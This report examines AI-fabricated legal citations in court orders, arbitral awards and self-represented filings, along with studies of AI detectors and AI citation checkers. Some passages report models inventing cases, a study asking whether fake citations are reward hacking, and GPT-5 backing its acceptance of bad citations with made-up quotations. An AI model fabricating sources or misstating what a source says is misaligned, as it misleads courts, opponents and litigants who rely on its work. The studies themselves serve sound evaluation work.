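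Shahid pointed this out when she asked for permission to appeal and again in her brief. Lynch ignored the point and filed a response in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant (Watkins, 2025, *Shahid v. Esaam*). One of them supported a request for legal fees. The appeal court fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could, and ordered a new hearing on Shahid's request. It did not determine who had put the invented cases in the order.

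Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, which would normally defeat a challenge to the trial court's findings. Watkins held that the invented cases rebutted the presumption that the trial court had followed the law. The fabrications had harmed Shahid, and they helped her challenge only because she knew about them.

In San Diego, the losing side's lawyer drafted the order. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog living with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Bonar, represented her without charge. Munoz cited *Marriage of Twigg*, a nonexistent case she had found in a blogger's article on Reddit. Bonar also cited *Marriage of Teegarden*. A real case has that name, but it concerns spousal support and has a different citation.

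The family court rejected Torres's request and told his lawyer to write up the order. Her draft cited both cases, and the court approved it as matching its oral ruling. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the appeal opinion as training material. According to the opinion, Torres's side first called the cases fake about a year after the hearing, while trying to revive a dismissed appeal. Bonar insisted that *Twigg* was real and supplied more false details about it. She later explained that she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the court's record.

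The appeal judges agreed that the family court had erred by relying on fictional cases. But they held that Torres had lost the right to complain, because his own lawyer had drafted the order and not objected to it. They left the order in place and fined Bonar $5,000.

The ruling gives lawyers a strong reason to check any order they draft, even one that goes against their client. But it is hard on Torres, who did not write the order and is still bound by it. The judges noted that the family court might have reached the same result using real law, but without a transcript they could not easily tell.

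### The annulled Québec award

Parties who choose arbitration pay a private decision-maker to decide their dispute instead of a judge, and they usually give up the right to appeal. In Québec, a court can set aside an award only on a few grounds, such as a failure to follow the agreed procedure, and a mistake of law is not one of them. The losing side has three months to apply.

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a care provider that claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came nearly three years after the health body had refused to pay. On 8 August 2025, after a half-day hearing, arbitrator Michel Jeanniot dismissed the claim as late.

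His own reasoning relied on five references: an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award. The provider and its trade association showed that the case numbers led to unrelated decisions, and a legal publisher confirmed that the award did not exist. They applied to the court on 5 and 6 November, days before the three-month deadline.

The health body argued that expert evidence was needed to show that Jeanniot had used AI. Judge Martin Sheehan replied that a civil court needs only proof on the balance of probabilities. Because every authority behind Jeanniot's reasoning was fictitious, Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his decision to AI and failed to review the result. The parties had chosen Jeanniot, so the delegation broke the procedure they had agreed on. Sheehan annulled the award in April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's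 *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

The evidence that Jeanniot delegated the decision to AI is weaker than the evidence that the authorities were false. He might have decided for himself that the claim was late and then used AI to find support. Sheehan answered that writing reasons is part of deciding. He quoted an earlier judgment that said judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. He thought a closer look at the authorities might have made Jeanniot reconsider.

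That argument also counts against proposed orders, since a judge who signs a lawyer's draft skips the same test. US courts have long accepted the practice, perhaps because the judge has normally announced a decision before the lawyer starts writing.

Jeanniot's result may have been right, since Sheehan himself cited real authority for the view that a contract can require early notice of a claim. The two sides still spent two days in court over an award that followed a half-day hearing, and they must now arbitrate again.

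### Two federal judges' chambers

Faulty text can also come from the judge's own staff. In October 2025 Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked two federal judges whether AI had contributed to rulings they had withdrawn that summer, and both confirmed that it had.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused on 30 June to dismiss a shareholder suit against the company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers told him that his opinion misattributed quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases, according to Grassley (2025). Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. His chambers already banned this, but only by word of mouth. Neals withdrew the opinion, and Law360 reports that his corrected version again refused to dismiss the suit.

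On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order misquoted the law and referred to four people who did not appear in the case, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* recounts. The state's lawyers complained, and he replaced the order within three days. At first he called the errors "clerical" and declined to explain them. Wingate (2025) later disclosed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court records.

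Both judges said that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool whose results clerks verify. In each case, an early draft skipped that review and went onto the public record. Each letter contains the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft was issued under his name. Because the judges were describing their own mistakes, their letters are good evidence that staff used AI but weaker evidence of how well the usual review works.

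Neals put his ban in writing and said he had strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches printed copies of all cited cases to the final version. Wingate's change looks more useful because it can catch an error whatever its source. A written ban works only if staff obey it, and Neals's intern had broken the law school's strict policy as well as the judge's ban.

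Both judges took the faulty rulings off the public docket so that nobody would rely on them. Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025) reports that Wingate refused the state's request to restore the original order. A clearly marked copy would also have prevented reliance, while letting outsiders see what had gone wrong.

### How much an appeal can fix

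| Ruling | Who raised the errors | When | What had to be redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Payne* | The appeal court | Six months later | The order on a new trial |
| *Shahid* | The losing party | On appeal | The hearing and the order |
| Dog custody | The losing party | About a year later | Nothing |
| Québec award | The losing parties | Within three months | The arbitration |
| CorMedix | The losing party | 22 days later | The opinion |
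| Mississippi order | The losing party | Within three days | The order |

The quickest corrections came in the two federal cases. A company and a state government had lawyers ready to read the rulings closely, and neither had to appeal. Shahid needed the court's permission before it would hear her appeal. Torres reached the appeal court but had already lost his best argument. A party without a lawyer may not know that a judge's order can cite a case that doesn't exist, or how to prove it.

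These rulings came to light because someone challenged them. Most trial court orders are never appealed, and Charlotin's database cannot include an order whose false citations no court has noticed. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, told Grassley that it does not systematically track even how judges respond to AI use in filings. Nobody can say how many signed orders rest on invented cases. The known examples are too few to suggest that the problem is common, but there would also be few known examples if most such orders went unnoticed.

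Checking citations before signing would take much less time than an appeal. The orders in *Shahid* and the dog custody case each cited only two cases, so at five minutes per case a judge could have looked them up in ten minutes. The five references in the Québec award would have taken 25 minutes. A judge who signs 20 two-case orders a week would spend over three hours on this and usually find nothing, which is a real burden in a busy family court, but one missed fabrication can lead to an appeal and a second hearing.

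Some courts have begun by asking more of lawyers. Eleven days after *Shahid*, a judge in Atlanta issued Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025), which covers proposed orders as well as briefs. A colleague adopted a similar order in 2026. But Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that Georgia's Court of Appeals dealt with another faulty order drafted by a party's lawyer in June 2026, and called the situation "regrettable".

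Rules on judges' use of AI can miss errors that lawyers introduce. Since September 2025, a California standard has told judges to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material when they use AI in deciding cases. The judges in the dog custody case pointed out that, as worded, the standard appears to cover only AI use by judges and their staff. They urged courts to verify the citations in drafts from lawyers too, because a judge who never uses AI can still sign a lawyer's AI-written draft.

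## The growth of AI-drafted filings by people without lawyers

In the US entries in Charlotin's database, courts have caught people without lawyers citing false material more often than they have caught lawyers. Those entries do not show how many people now draft with AI, how often their drafts are wrong, or whether they are bringing more cases than before. Each of these questions needs its own evidence, because extra filings take up a court's time even when every citation is real.

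### How many complaints show signs of AI

In *Detection Objection*, Stanford researchers tried to measure AI drafting of complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) in four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that they found signs of AI in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026, up from near zero in 2022. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, the share was similar in San Francisco, and the figures exclude debt collection cases. The researchers say nobody had measured this before in state trial courts, which handle nearly all US cases.

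An AI detector scores each document on features that are more common in machine-written text, and the user chooses how high a score must be for a document to count as AI-written. That choice is hard for legal writing, because its narrow vocabulary and reused stock passages give a detector few distinguishing features. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on the settings. A figure for the share of filings written by AI therefore means little unless its source explains how the settings were chosen.

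To choose settings on better grounds, the researchers needed filings whose origin they knew. People almost certainly wrote the filings from before ChatGPT. For AI examples, the researchers used Charlotin's database, since a filing that cites invented cases very probably came from a chatbot. They combined these filings with a set of controls in a benchmark called PhantomDocket. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) puts the number of filings with fake citations at nearly 1,000. A method called ScoreMix uses a detector's scores to estimate how many new complaints look more like the filings with fake citations than like those from before ChatGPT.

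A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows why this helps. Suppose a strict setting flags 80% of known AI filings, 2% of pre-ChatGPT filings and 30% of new complaints. Subtracting the false alarms and scaling up for the misses gives an AI share of

(30 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) = 36%.

A loose setting might flag 99%, 85% and 90% of the same groups. The raw result is three times as high, but the estimate, (90 − 85) ÷ (99 − 85), is still 36%. However, small errors in the measured rates change the estimate much more at the loose setting. If it actually flags 87% of the old filings, not 85%, the estimate falls to 25%.

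The benchmark's AI examples come from people careless enough to file invented cases. A draft that a lawyer tidied up with AI probably resembles those examples less, which is one reason to think the estimates are low. Stanford HAI calls them conservative. The controls also have to separate a chatbot's style from an amateur's, because most of the US filings in Charlotin's database came from people without lawyers.

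Focal News reports that in Santa Clara, the share of self-represented litigants' complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints also had signs of AI. The share across all complaints was not far above a third, so lawyers must have filed most of them. Lawyers probably also filed most of the AI-assisted complaints, so a rule aimed only at people without lawyers would miss much of the AI drafting.

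None of these percentages is an error rate. The Stanford method makes them easy to mistake for one, because its examples all contain invented cases. But a complaint can resemble those examples in style and still cite only real law. There seems to be no published figure for how many AI-drafted complaints contain a false citation. Dan Ho, a law professor and co-author of the study, also worries about AI that invents nothing but still makes unreliable arguments.

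Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 200 federal court complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased.

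One false alarm in 800 suggests that wrongful flags did not distort this result much, although the sample is skewed towards lawyers' filings and so is a weak test of Pangram's accuracy on those by other people. Missed AI text is a bigger concern, because the Stanford researchers found that existing detectors, including Pangram, either failed on court filings or needed extensive tuning. The 18% figure is therefore probably too low.

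### More cases, and more paper in each

Shah and Levy found that federal cases with a self-represented party averaged 23,210 a year from fiscal 2005 to 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. These cases had stayed near 11% of all cases for two decades but reached 16.8% in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from self-represented plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

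*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports almost the same percentages for a different measure. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and an average of 16.94% in the nearly three years after it. Their share was 22.3% by the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Both studies leave out prisoners' cases, which may be why their figures are lower than the share of about a third that ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* gives for federal lawsuits and appeals together.

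Neither study proves that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But the pattern is consistent with AI being a cause. The share rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases, where the plaintiff's main task at the start is to tell a story in legal form, and barely changed in intellectual property cases. In all but six states, filings in 2025 exceeded the highest year before ChatGPT, which makes a local cause unlikely.

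But visible AI drafting is too rare to explain all of the increase. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after, so about 35% of the later filings are in excess of the earlier average. Cohen-Sasson checked complaints from two fast-growing categories for three signs of AI drafting: even sentence lengths, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints written without a court form, the share with strong signs of AI rose by only 13.9 percentage points. Some people may have heavily edited AI-drafted text, or learned from a chatbot that they had a claim and then written the complaint themselves. Other causes may also have contributed.

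The evidence from state courts is weaker. Civil filings there rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts says court administrators do not know whether AI is responsible. AI probably explains little of that increase, since only 1% of the 2023 federal complaints that Shah and Levy examined showed signs of it.

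The growth in cases means more work for judges, because so far the new cases take as long as the old ones and more happens in each. In the first 180 days of a self-represented case, the docket, or court record, used to gain an average of 16.9 entries, such as motions, responses and orders. By the second quarter of 2025 it gained 23.3. Together with the growth in cases, this raised the total number of entries per court by 158%. Cases in which the parties had lawyers also became busier, going from 18.2 entries to 22.5, so people without lawyers are not the only source of the increase.

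AI-assisted complaints also contain more citations to check. The complaints Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-assisted had a median of 6 legal citations per 1,000 words, including statutes and regulations, compared with 4.4 for the others. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint would have 30 citations instead of 22. If each takes five minutes to check, the extra citations add 40 minutes.

Judges disagree about how serious this is. GigaLaw's *AI-Generated Legal Filings Creating Burdens for Court System* quotes one who called it "an existential threat to the federal courts". Magistrate Judge Braswell of Colorado is less worried, and she and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). Both views may be right, since clear complaints take less time to understand than rambling ones, but a court can still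 receive too many complaints.

### Immigration petitions and the Colorado forecast

Chief Magistrate Judge Scott Varholak expects Braswell's court to receive 7,000 civil filings in 2026, about double its usual number. He attributes the surge to both immigration petitions and AI-assisted suits by people without lawyers, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). Karlik (2026) reports that immigration had already pushed filings above 4,000 in 2025, seemingly for the first time.

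These are habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to decide whether the government is holding someone lawfully. They multiplied after the federal government claimed broad authority to detain people without bond while it tries to deport them. Colorado received 39 in December 2025 and 157 in March 2026, according to Rocky Mountain Voice. At the March rate, the court would receive about 1,570 from March to December, more than a fifth of the forecast total and perhaps half of the increase over 2025.

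Other federal courts have had even larger surges that can be explained without AI. The federal court in Sacramento received one immigration habeas case in 2022 and nearly 3,900 in the first five months of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike*.

AI's part in the Colorado forecast is harder to estimate. Shah and Levy excluded cases under the statute that detainees use, so the national growth they found is separate from the immigration wave. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, the region that includes Colorado had the country's highest share of AI-flagged complaints, 33%. So Varholak is probably right that AI contributes. The two causes can also overlap, since a detainee without a lawyer, or a relative, may ask a chatbot to draft the petition.

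The court has coped better than the forecast might suggest. The Denver Gazette's *Colorado’s federal judges slash motions backlog to lowest in years* reports that only 37 civil motions had waited six months or more at the 30 September count, the fewest since 2017. The figure does not show how many extra hours the judges worked, or whether they gave each motion less time.

### How courts ration their attention

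Courts generally cannot turn lawsuits away, and only Congress can add federal judges. But courts can limit what each person files and how much time each filing gets. In 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado issued an order on how it initially reviews immigration petitions from people without lawyers, then replaced it with a second order that year.

Page limits reduce the number of claims a judge has to read in each document. Many federal courts limit motions to 20 or 25 pages. These limits used to matter mostly to lawyers, but people without lawyers can now use a chatbot to fill 25 pages as easily as five. A tighter limit would save the judge and the opponent time, but it would not reduce the number of documents, which rose from 16.9 to 23.3 entries per case. It can also hurt someone who does not know which facts matter and cuts the wrong ones.

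A filing ban stops a particular person from submitting anything more unless, typically, a lawyer signs it or a judge gives permission. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal used this approach to deal with AI-drafted filings in a November 2026 ruling. A ban can work well against someone who files every week, but most people who use AI do not file that often, and a court cannot ban someone before their first filing. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of other complaints.

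The British Columbia Court of Appeal stated in October 2026 that it cannot give such filings an unlimited hearing. The same is true of any court with a fixed number of judges. A court has to decide how much of a filing to read before it knows whether the filing has merit. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, lower courts or special triage procedures, and letting judges use AI themselves. Faster triage saves more time but is more likely to miss a good claim in a badly drafted filing.

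### What the other side pays

A defendant cannot safely ignore even a hopeless lawsuit, because a court can enter judgment against a party that does not respond. Lawyers describe a wave of suits against mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026). The complaints contain fabricated citations and arguments that courts have already rejected.

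Little public data exists on the cost of defending these suits. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs 20 hours to read the complaint, check its citations and write a motion to dismiss it, the defendant pays $6,000. The plaintiff pays a filing fee of $405, or nothing at first if the court waives it. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, so the defendant bears that cost even after winning. A judge can order a self-represented plaintiff to pay some of it as a sanction, but the plaintiff may not have the money.

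Fee waivers affect whether courts or defendants do the work of checking a filing. When a court waives the fee, federal law requires it to dismiss a claim it finds frivolous, and it often does so before the defendant has to answer, so the court's staff do most of the work. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Applied to average quarterly filings, those shares imply that cases with a waiver rose by about 31%, from roughly 1,760 to 2,310, while cases without one rose by about 72%, from 2,400 to 4,120. Much of the new work has therefore probably gone straight to defendants.

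Some defendants settle, and among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Many of those plaintiffs presumably had a valid claim. Others may have received a few thousand dollars from a company that would have spent more to win. Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, by lawyers at Stradley Ronon, advises companies to assess every such suit early and consistently, to control costs while still responding fairly. Government agencies can do this too, but taxpayers pay for their lawyers, and Shah and Levy warn that agencies cannot easily expand their legal staff to keep up.

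### What people without lawyers stand to gain

The same $6,000 is also why people turn to chatbots. Someone owed $4,000 in wages cannot sensibly pay a lawyer by the hour to recover it, so without AI they may rely on a search engine or file no complaint at all. Ho points out that AI could improve complaints from people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. A company that already employs good lawyers gains much less from an AI draft.

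AI has not clearly helped these plaintiffs win. In the cases from Cohen-Sasson's sample that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end early, and their plaintiffs were no more likely to win a judgment. Chatbots may write polished complaints that omit what a judge needs, or they may encourage people with weaker claims to sue, in which case the complaints may be as good as the facts allow. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

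Still, more people can succeed even if the success rate falls. Shah and Levy found that the mix of outcomes barely changed after ChatGPT. Dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% of resolved cases, and settlements from 20% to 23%. The number of cases roughly doubled, so many more people got a settlement. Cohen-Sasson adds that getting a hearing has value even for those who lose. He is more doubtful that the new filers are the people access-to-justice campaigns usually have in mind, since the share with fee waivers fell. But the number with waivers rose, and many people who earn too much for a waiver cannot afford a lawyer either.

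Duties to verify are hardest on people without lawyers. Many cannot afford Westlaw or Lexis, though free databases exist. Williams (2026) reviewed the New York courts' AI rules in *From Process to Evidence* and concluded that the burden of complying falls most heavily on those least able to bear it. Even legal aid programs, which help people who cannot pay, have to track their own error rates.

A $1,000 fine that a law firm can treat as a business expense could be a month's rent for a tenant. Some people with valid claims may read about such fines and decide not to sue, which court records would not show. Without any penalty, though, opponents and court staff still have to do the checking, even when the plaintiff ignored a clear warning.

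Courts could reduce the risk by asking for fewer citations. A federal complaint has to set out facts and a legal basis for the claim, but it rarely needs to cite earlier cases. The federal courts' standard complaint form for people without lawyers includes an instruction not to make legal arguments. A plaintiff who follows it has few citations to get wrong, and a judge can strike an invented case from a complaint and still consider the facts. This works less well when the defendant moves to dismiss, because the plaintiff then has to respond with legal arguments.

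## Can software check citations for the courts?

Looking up citations is repetitive and usually has a clear answer, so it is an obvious job for software. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces a tool for lawyers. Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) describes free tools from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, a large free database of US court opinions. RefChecker does a similar job for academic references. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a June 2026 study by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson of Princeton University, measures how well AI models check citations. It also measures how often AI models invent cases, which affects how many of a checker's warnings will be right.

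### How often models invent cases

The Princeton researchers worked backwards from real filings with false citations to prompts that could have produced them. One of their 92 prompts was a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation, with details of the plaintiff's finances and an instruction to cite relevant cases. The researchers gave the prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each once the default for free users. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist, or if the name did not match the case at that volume and page.

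The GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, but the rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. A brief with 40 citations would contain an average of 0.5 fabricated ones at the GPT-4o rate and 2.6 at the GPT-5.1 rate.

Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o models. Obscure cases may make for better-tailored arguments, but they take longer to check because a law clerk may need to search for them instead of recognizing them at once.

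These models are all out of date, and the newest measurements come from Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions based on Thai court decisions and checked the statute sections they cited against a database of Thai statutes. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections without inventing any. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. The worst model, a small one that anyone can download, invented 53% of the sections it cited.

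The best models have improved a great deal, but a model is more likely to guess a real statute section by chance than a real case. If a law has 100 sections, any number from 1 to 100 refers to a real one, whereas a case citation is right only if the name, volume and page all match. The same models may therefore invent more US cases than Thai statute sections, but there seem to be no comparable figures for late-2026 models on US case law.

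The choice of model also makes a big difference. With a search tool, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $1.74 per question and the smallest models about a tenth of a cent. Someone drafting a complaint with a free chatbot may get one of the cheaper models. Searching helped the models that did it. With the tool, all 13 proprietary models invented almost no sections, while several small models that rarely or never used it still invented up to 24% of the sections they cited.

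But a search tool does not guarantee a correct answer. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an older evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, even though they searched real legal databases.

Asking a model for citations can lead it to fabricate them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether training has taught models to produce answers that look well sourced, whether or not the sources exist. Among models trained to follow instructions, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. The share was 45% when the prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources.

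These were fairly small open models, mostly from 2024, so the percentages do not carry over to current products. Naboulsi also concludes that the results do not prove training rewards caused the fabrication, because the models may simply have been following the instruction. Still, a request for a legal brief is nearly always a request for citations, which may be part of why legal drafting has had visible trouble.

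### How the Princeton benchmark works

The researchers built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to test a citation checker on documents with known errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and put errors into half of the excerpts. They added 300 short statements that older language models had written about what real cases decided, checked each against Westlaw, and found that only 42 were right. The full benchmark has 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are bad.

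The researchers created five types of error. They made nonexistent cases by replacing the citation with random numbers and a made-up law report series, and mismatches by swapping in the name or citation of another real case. They made wrong-page errors by changing the page number to another page in the same decision, and misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms. They misrepresented cases by changing the description of what the court had decided to make it false.

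The checker is an agent, meaning an AI model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses another. It first lists every citation, quotation and statement of law in the excerpt. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, open an opinion, search within an opinion or search the web. After each action, it marks each item on the list as correct, false or still pending. It has to stop after 30 actions.

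### What the software caught and missed

The researchers ran their tests on 390 of the excerpts. When GPT-5, a model from August 2025, ran in this agent, it found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of its flags were real errors (its precision). Without the agent's search tools, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors.

The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, using the model Opus 4.8. It was more cautious, with a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%. Both models now have successors, which probably do better.

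| Type of error | Number in benchmark | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 158 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation do not match | 189 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented case | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Most of these percentages are based on about 50 test errors each, so differences of a few points mean little. The perfect score on nonexistent cases is also partly due to the test method, because chatbots usually invent cases in real series of law reports, which look more plausible than cases in a series nobody has heard of. But GPT-5 also caught every mismatched name, which is a better test of the same skill.

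The misquotations may be harder to spot than many real ones, because they keep the original's meaning and nearly all its words. In *Noland*, by contrast, key words from some of the fabricated quotations did not appear anywhere in the cited decisions. Software that can open those decisions should easily detect the missing words.

Of the missed errors the researchers examined, 36.7% occurred because GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 actions before checking the citation. It often repeated a lookup that had already failed instead of concluding that the case did not exist. Another 30.6% were reliability failures, such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format. A higher limit and a better model would probably fix many of both kinds of failure.

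Real briefs would be harder for the agent to check than the benchmark's excerpts, which average 3.5 citations each. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 actions per excerpt. At that rate, a 40-citation brief would take about 175 actions, and the longest brief the researchers collected, with over 1,000 citations, would take more than 4,000.

Some apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes. The agent found more than ten slips that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. A lawyer would want to know about these before filing, but a court looking for invented cases would have to separate them from the serious errors.

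### Why most flags could be false alarms

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are bad, far more than a court should expect. How common errors are in the material greatly affects what share of the software's flags are right.

Suppose Claude Code checks 1,000 citations with the benchmark's overall share of errors, so that 246 are bad and 754 are sound. With a recall of 62.8%, it finds 154 of the bad ones. Since 76.1% of its flags are right, it must raise about 203 flags in all, and 49 of them are false. The share of sound citations that it wrongly flags is therefore

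49 ÷ 754 = about 6%.

If only one citation in 100 is bad, then out of 1,000 citations Claude Code finds 6 of the 10 bad ones and wrongly flags about 64 of the 990 sound ones. Only 6 of its roughly 70 flags are right. Its error rates are the same as before, but there are far fewer bad citations to find and far more sound ones to flag by mistake.

The calculation is approximate because the study scores segments of text, not whole citations. A single citation can come with a quotation and a statement of law, each of which can trigger its own flag. By the same calculation, GPT-5 would wrongly flag 40% of sound citations, and at the lower error rate only one in 48 of its flags would be right. The 40% figure probably overstates how many separate citations GPT-5 would wrongly flag, but its flags would still be much less reliable than Claude Code's.

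Even if only one flag in eleven marks a real error, the flags could save a lot of time. At five minutes per citation, a full check at this error rate takes a clerk 500 minutes for each error found. Checking only the 70 flagged citations takes 350 minutes and finds 6 errors, or about one an hour. But the other 4 of the 10 errors get through, and a clerk who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may be quick to dismiss the next flag.

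The flags would be more reliable on drafts from a weaker model. If 6.57% of citations were bad, as in GPT-5.1's drafts, about two in five flags would be correct. The software can therefore be more useful to a lawyer who knows that a chatbot wrote the draft than to a court that receives both careful and careless briefs.

These figures are also a reason to have a person check each flagged citation before anyone is accused. If a court ordered lawyers to explain every flagged citation, most of the lawyers it questioned would have done nothing wrong.

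### Checking what a case supports

A simple lookup to confirm that a cited authority exists would miss many of the errors courts already see. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, 933 of 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) separately tested whether 14 model configurations could tell if a cited source supported the passage that cited it. Each model received a passage from a court opinion or brief and the text of the cited source. When a citation gave a page number, the model received only that page of the source. Some of the citations were sound. In others, Verma had substituted a different case or changed only the page.

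The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the new case came from an unrelated document, and 74% to 93% when it came from elsewhere in the same opinion. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

Verma's models accepted many wrong pages even though they had the right text. This complicates the explanation that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give for the Princeton findings in their blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* They attribute the poor results on page numbers to missing information, not to the models' ability. Better databases would help, but they would not solve the whole problem.

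Verma looked at why GPT-5 accepted bad citations. In one example, a passage quoted a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the page supplied was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation quoted a made-up sentence as if it were on the page. About two-thirds of its misses came with a similar explanation. A clerk who read only the explanation could easily believe it.

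When GPT-5 missed an error in a passage with a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught these errors with almost no computation. A sensible checker would use text search for quotations and use the language model only for questions that require judgment.

Verma also told the models to check the page more strictly, which mostly made them flag more citations, whether good or bad. The share of wrong pages they caught in court opinions rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but the share of good citations that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged in those opinions also rose, from 12% to 36%.

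Wrong page numbers are hard to catch, but they are often harmless, since the case may support the point a few pages away. Missing them does not show that the models would miss a case that supports the opposite of what a brief claims. The models also date from early 2026 or before.

*Commit or Abstain?* tests a related weakness in newer but cheaper models. Each question gave a passage citing a case and asked which of several statements described what that case decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, none of the statements was right, and the models could answer that none was. The six language models still picked a statement in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions.

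The paper also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a statement for 30% of the questions that had no right answer, but rejected 26% of the questions that had one. Accepting a language model's answer only when a decision model agreed, and sending the remaining questions to a person, halved wrong citations.

The most accurate language model in that test cost 66 cents per 1,000 questions. At that price, a court could run several checkers on every brief, and nearly all the cost would be paying people to review what the checkers flag.

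### When the database does not have the case

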